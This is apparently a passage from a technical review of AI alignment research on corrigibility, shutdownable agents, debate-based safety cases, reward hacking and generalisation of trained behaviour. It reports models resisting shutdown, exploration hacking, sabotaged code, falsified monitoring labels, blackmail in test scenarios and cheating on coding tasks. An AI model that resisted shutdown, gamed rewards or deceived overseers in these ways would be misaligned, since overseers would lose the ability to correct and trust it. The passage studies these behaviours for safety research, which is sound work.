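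The situation may also become less rare, because an agent that plans ahead has a reason to look for passwords. If people approve half of the agent's proposals, and each approved one is worth 1 point, asking earns half a point for the task on average. Acting alone with a password earns a full point, and the faulty objective still awards the points for deference. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward that differs from the designers' true utility "even only rarely" can lead to very bad outcomes, in theory and in practice.

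Nayebi's guarantee does not require the agent's beliefs about human values to converge, but it does require the learned scores to be accurate in situations that training never covered. That is as hard to establish as the accuracy of predictions about untried actions. Designers can reduce the problem by programming some objectives directly. For example, a program can easily check whether the agent waited, but it can't easily check whether a message is true or an action is irreversible.

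For language models, Nayebi suggested stand-ins for each objective, such as checking statements against retrieved documents to measure truthfulness, and regarded the rest as an ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. In a February 2026 revision, Nayebi added that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### Errors over many rounds

Nayebi extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and can create other agents, which inherit the same five objectives. This version has to rule out unapproved actions that would pay off later. The proof therefore requires each safety margin (the 4 points left over when the agent waits, for instance) to exceed

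2γ/(1 − γ) × the highest possible score in one round,

where γ is the discount factor for later rounds.

Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 in the most favourable case. But the order of the weights makes the limit stricter. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, while the highest possible score is more than 4α₄ because it includes three larger weights. So γ must be below 1/9, and below 1/11 to satisfy all three margins at once. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. For larger values of γ, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards, but the cap would have to reduce future scores without reducing the margins.

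The bound on failure is proportional to the error but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A failure in a late round barely lowers the agent's discounted score, so even a nearly optimal policy might include one. Nayebi's bound therefore multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. If γ is 0.05, the multiplier is as follows.

| Rounds | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
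| 5 | 168,421 |
| 10 | about 5 × 10¹¹ |

Real failures could be much rarer than this worst case, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about an agent that works for hours. Nayebi also bounds the chance that people gradually lose control even when none of these failures occurs, but over ten rounds that bound allows about a 95% chance of losing almost all control. An agent that judged the first four objectives one round at a time would have no reason to sacrifice them for later gains. For that, training would have to make the agent short-sighted about those four objectives but not about its task.

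### Checking an agent that someone has altered

Nayebi's proofs also assume that the agent keeps its objectives. In an open-ended setting, an attacker might overwrite them, and people would then need to check whether the altered agent was safe. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could run any given program and violate corrigibility only if that program finishes, so a test that worked for every agent and environment would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

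Nayebi argues that the question becomes tractable over a limited number of steps, and calls this a "decidable island". According to the proposition, a fast randomised test can decide whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The proof does not establish this, because its test runs the agent many times and passes the agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass.

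A fast test for whether an agent has exactly zero risk of misbehaving probably does not exist. An agent could guess a solution to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess was right, so the test would also be a fast way to find out whether the puzzle had a solution. Repeated trials can give weaker assurance. For example, 30,000 runs without a violation are good evidence that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per run, as long as the agent behaves the same way outside the tests.

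### Why choose so few objectives?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues for a short list of objectives on the grounds that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. The paper models alignment as a conversation in which N people and machines must approximately agree on M objectives. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

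M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, where ε is the disagreement they tolerate. This holds even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The formula makes alignment intractable only if the number of objectives is enormous. Ignoring the constant factor, ten participants with a tolerance of 1% need about 3,300 bits for five objectives. They need about 3.3 million bits for five thousand objectives, which is no more data than a small photograph contains. The number of objectives would be large enough to matter if people needed a separate one for each of an astronomical number of situations. The theorem does not show whether human values are like that or whether a manageable number of principles could generate most of them.

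Nayebi's other results concern the number of possible situations, D. For a broad class of conversations, the communication needed also grows in proportion to D, and participants who learn by sampling may need a number of samples exponential in D to find a rare situation that matters. Choosing five objectives reduces M but not D. Someone who tests situations at random needs about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million case. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on the situations where errors would be most dangerous. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing which situations those are.

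### Agents that do not mind when they stop

Elliott Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences about shutdown without requiring it to ask for approval. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent reliably prevents people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing this preference by giving the agent "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is the course of events up to shutdown.

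For example, a POST agent prefers collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one coin in five steps, but it has no preference between either of these and collecting one coin in two steps. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of options. This differs from indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between the short trajectory and each of the long ones, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long ones.

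Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late, and early shutdown has a 90% probability. The agent could pay 1 to reduce that probability to 10%. An ordinary agent would pay, because its expected utility would rise from 11 to 18. A POST agent would compare the outcomes for each shutdown time separately, 10 with 9 and 20 with 19, and would not pay.

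This argument requires training to produce the right pattern of preferences, including in situations that training did not cover, but it does not require the agent to learn what people want. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose randomly between trajectory lengths. They had the agent play a series of episodes that it could not tell apart, and reduced its reward when it repeated a length. In a simplified version with two episodes and a 10% reduction for a repeat, always choosing the same length earns a total reward of 1.9, while choosing at random earns 1.95 on average. The agent cannot do better by alternating, because it doesn't know which episode it is in.

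In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger reinforcement learning agents and to two language models. They measured *usefulness*, the share of the achievable reward an agent earns given the length it chooses, and *neutrality*, the randomness of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split and 0.75 for a split of about 79 to 21. In tests on new examples, the agents scored as follows.

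| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning (A2C) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two reinforcement learning agents were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward. The language models did much less well in a test that differed from their training. The test let them pay to influence when shutdown happened, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training roughly halved the average probability that they would. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. This is a large improvement, but an agent with a 30% chance of interfering at each of five independent opportunities has an 83% chance of interfering at least once. Both models had learned the trained task almost perfectly, so more training on the same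 task would probably not remove the rest.

### Usefulness and its price

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the "safety tax" on POST agents is high. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. If the short game offers one coin and the long game two, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects two, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Both agents have perfect usefulness scores, because the measure compares an agent only with the best policy for the length it chose. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

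Thornley argues that POST agents remain useful because they pursue their goals effectively within each trajectory length. The loss in Thorstad's example arises when the agent could do more by controlling how long it runs, which is also when it has a reason to resist shutdown. People who want it to finish a long task can leave it running, but they would lose more if the task required the agent to decide how long to continue.

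Nayebi's design has a different drawback, because the agent asks a person to approve every action. Someone who gets thousands of requests a day may start approving them all, and the guarantee of benefit then fails. The agent could instead ask for approval of whole plans, but the person might overlook a dangerous step.

Thorstad is more optimistic that training can instil the right behaviour. Some arguments that agents would resist shutdown assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, regardless of how that function applies to new situations. Thorstad replies that modern systems generalise from concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn to accept shutdown, or to apply Nayebi's five objectives, in most unfamiliar situations, though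 Nayebi's theorem requires accuracy in all of them.

Thorstad discusses experiments in which instructions reduced models' resistance to shutdown but did not always eliminate it. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In another study, further clarification eliminated resistance in three leading models. As Thorstad points out, Schlatter and colleagues did not test situations in which continuing would cause serious harm.

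A model might also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts the request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and giving the agents a way to verify the sender's signature. Agents that did not comply gave reasons such as prioritising the task. The study also examined how easily agents could tell they were being tested, since an agent that complies only during tests would appear corrigible but ignore real shutdown requests.

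## Safety arguments for language models that keep training, from 2025

An agent that behaves badly in unfamiliar situations might still be safe if its developers notice each mistake and train the agent not to repeat it. Some recent safety arguments for language models therefore assume that training continues while people use the model. Under these arguments, the model can get things wrong at first, as long as its mistakes are small enough to correct.

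### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano described the simplest case in 2021. As Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a setting is *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can lose, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before developers retrain the system on the results. With a perfect training objective, continued training could keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

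ρk√T.

If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the bound allows a loss of 100,000 over a million decisions, or 10% of the maximum possible loss. Over 100 million decisions it allows only 1%. New situations still cause errors, but each does little harm and retraining corrects it. Because the bound limits total harm, it is a safety claim as well as a claim about learning. The usual proofs of such bounds assume a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have, so it is reasonable to hope that the bound holds for language models, but this has not been proved.

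The argument fails if a single bad decision can destroy the value of all million decisions. In that case ρ is a million, and even with k = 1 the bound allows a loss of a billion, a thousand times the total value at stake. A low error rate does not help much, because even a small risk of disaster per decision adds up over a million of them. Retraining cannot get a system out of a trap, which is why the agents described earlier asked a mentor first.

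### A safety case based on debate

The perfect objective is also a problem, because people cannot reliably judge the work of a system more capable than they are. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched how debate might provide a good enough objective. Their paper outlines a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting is an AI company where an agent does AI research and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

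During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, and a model that simulates human judgement decides who wins. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, a "prover" called Alice supports her answer with subclaims, and an "estimator" called Bob assigns probabilities to them. The safety case includes four claims about this process.

The first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. This requires the debaters' behaviour to have converged. Developers can check whether further training still brings improvement, but a debater may have stopped improving only because it never tries some of its best arguments. It might avoid them on purpose so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*,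 meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards. They suggest, for example, training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, to see whether Alice's reward falls. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

The second claim is that an agent in such an equilibrium answers wrongly in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Buhl and colleagues support this by comparing debate with an ideal procedure in which a judge assesses every line of argument and counterargument. Debate follows only one line, but that line is evidence of the right answer, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of which moves were best. The comparison fails if a debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither side has the computing power to find. The new debate format is meant to make such arguments lose, but it gives useful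 answers only if small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the conclusion.

The second claim also depends on the judges. Their random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors would not, and the debaters would converge on whatever the judges wrongly accept. The assistant that learned to hide error messages had the same problem. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

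Third, the error rate must stay below some limit ε during deployment. The agent might not stay honest, because the tasks change or because it only pretended to be aligned during training. The developers would therefore continue to hold debates about every answer and action, and retrain the agent every k steps. The claim requires that the agent not interfere with retraining, but it does not require honesty to carry over to new situations by itself. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may need evidence that the agent will not interfere. Interference is a realistic concern, since Anthropic published case studies in July 2026 in which frontier models sabotaged code and falsified labels for AI monitoring.

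Even if retraining works, debate is not a perfect objective. Buhl and colleagues therefore give a regret bound of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms allow these average losses per decision:

| Decisions | Loss from delayed correction | Loss from errors that debate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 100 million | 1% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

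More training reduces the first loss but not the second.

The fourth claim is that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the agent coordinates its errors to do as much harm as possible. Developers would have to show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent cannot take that many before the reset. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and Z is 30. The agent makes 10 errors per run on average, and if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others has the same error rate. Developers would need to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

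The final check on each paper has a similar weakness. The developers would hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it passed them all. If each debate had an independent 5% chance of passing a false paper, three debates would all pass it only once in 8,000 cases. But the errors might not be independent, because a paper that exploited a bias of the judges could pass all three.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to risks over a system's whole life. This sketch at least includes training and checks during deployment. But Buhl and colleagues point out that continued training might also give the agent new abilities, which could let it do harm with fewer bad actions.

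### Why low average error is not enough

A judge or reward model can be accurate on nearly every answer and still be a poor target for optimisation. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues proved that a learned reward model with low average error does not guarantee low regret for a policy optimised against it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how bad the result can be for best-of-N sampling, a common method in which a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

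Let e² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses that the language model normally writes. Huang and colleagues proved that regret can grow in proportion to e√N, apart from logarithmic factors. The reason is that a type of response with probability 1/N can have an error of e√N without raising the mean squared error above e², because

(1/N) × (e√N)² = e².

Among N responses, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is of this type, and its inflated score can make it win.

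For example, suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score of 1, while all the others are worth 0.5 and get the correct score. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so e is only 0.01.

| Responses sampled (N) | Chance of returning a worthless one | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.00002 |

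The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but a larger sample is more likely to contain one of its mistakes. In experiments on mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

The danger recedes if the language model already writes good responses fairly often, so that the system does not have to search among very rare ones. Huang and colleagues measure this by *coverage*. For a policy π and the original language model π₀, it is

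C(π) = the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π.

The reward model's average error under π is at most e√C(π). If π chooses evenly among responses that make up 1% of the model's normal output, C is 100 and the average error is at most 0.1. A policy that always gave the worthless response in the example would have a C of 10,000, so the bound would allow an average error of 1, the full range of the scale.

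A designer can therefore limit the damage by penalising policies with a large C. Huang and colleagues built a method that does this. They proved that its regret stays on the order of e√C however many responses it samples, where C is now the coverage of the good policy it is compared with. In general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The designer still has to choose a suitable penalty, and the best choice depends on e and C, which the designer may not know.

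RLHF usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model instead, and this grows much more slowly. A policy that always gives the worthless response has a KL divergence of only ln 10,000, or about 9.2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is closely related to C, can ensure an improvement in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that this result requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the original policy.

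Continued training can also correct the reward model. Once the system gives the worthless response often, raters see it and can mark it down. This works in a low-stakes setting, as long as the raters can tell the response is worthless.

### Learning from many requirements

Developers could train a system on many separate requirements and test it on others, instead of relying on one reward model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) call this *Aligned-PAC learning* in *Alignment via Generalization*. It extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how well a learner does on new examples from the distribution it trained on.

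In this framework, a proxy consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it hits something in dangerous situations. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system's loss exceeds the threshold on a randomly drawn proxy. Once the car imitates humans well enough to meet the first threshold, imitating them better does not reduce this probability, so it cannot make up for collisions.

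Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculated how many new proxies developers need to test a finished system. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the developers want 95% confidence that at most 1% of proxies exceed their thresholds by more than 0.1. Under the theorem, they must draw 600 proxies at random and use 35 examples of each, or 21,000 in total, and the system must pass all 600 tests. Thirty-five examples expose a violation of that size at least half the time. If more than 1% of proxies had such violations, each test would have at least a 0.5% chance of finding one, and the chance of passing all 600 would be at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%.

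It takes far more proxies to estimate how much worse the system does on unseen proxies than on those it trained on. The paper's simplest method needs about 350,000 new proxies to keep the error in the average squared violation to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. The paper also proves that the number must grow like 1/ε² in the worst case, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many proxies.

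These numbers apply to testing. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many proxies a system must train on before it does well on unseen ones. Simple counting arguments give an answer for a finite set of possible systems, but the number is too large to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the standard bound for a violation rate of 1% would require about a trillion proxies.

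They do give a training method that repeatedly emphasises the proxies on which the system does worst. The method satisfies every training proxy if a single system could satisfy them all by some margin and if each round of training finds a nearly optimal system for the current emphasis. With 1,000 proxies and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 32,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. The theorem does not cover proxies left out of training.

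The framework links seen and unseen proxies by assuming that both are independent draws from the same distribution. Developers must also freeze the system before testing it, so if they change it after a failure, they need new proxies. Someone must also choose a distribution that represents what people want. Suppose accepting shutdown is one of 1,000 equally likely requirements. A test of 600 random draws has a 55% chance of never including it, and a system that violates only this requirement would still meet the 1% standard. The framework therefore gives only low-stakes guarantees unless its designers give critical requirements much more weight or test each of them separately.

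### Experiments with unfamiliar situations

Several experiments in 2026 tested how far trained behaviour carries over. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on 230,000 about systems that behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

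On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the first two usually did about equally well. On tests in which the copies acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this to 15%, and training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have overestimated the improvement.

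Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice worked better. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of these conversations improved the model as much as a set of similar temptations 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step that rewrote responses to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

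In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good behaviour can also spread from reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. It did significantly worse on three.

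When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it still cheated often. Training on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarding general helpfulness brought no significant gains on the representative tests, which suggests that the rewards mattered more than the topics.

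These results make it plausible that a model can learn something more general than its training examples, but they do not provide the error rates that a safety case needs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, came closer by looking for a formula. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did so in others. If p is the rate in the training domain and q the rate elsewhere, they found that

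Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For each of 14 pairs of domains, one line explained at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings.

If such a line had an α of −1 and a β of 0.5, rates of 97.7%, 50% and 2.3% in the training domain would correspond to rates of 50%, 16% and 2.3% elsewhere. Reducing the rate in the training domain 17-fold, from 2.3% to 0.13%, would reduce the rate elsewhere only to 0.6%. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to behave badly, so the same line might not apply to safety training. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were also less accurate for unsafe answers (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94).

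*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured a prompt's novelty by comparing the model's internal response to it with the model's average response to the harmful training data, both measured before the harmful training. The further a prompt was from that average, the less the training affected the model's answer. If good behaviour fades with distance in the same way, developers could use this measure to recognise requests for which they have little evidence of safety. The agents that ask mentors for help need a similar measure of distance.

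A model that keeps training must also retain its good behaviour while it learns other things. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs produced improvements that lasted through later reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model beneficial traits, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without any of that reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from this comparison whether the beneficial traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference. In separate work on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
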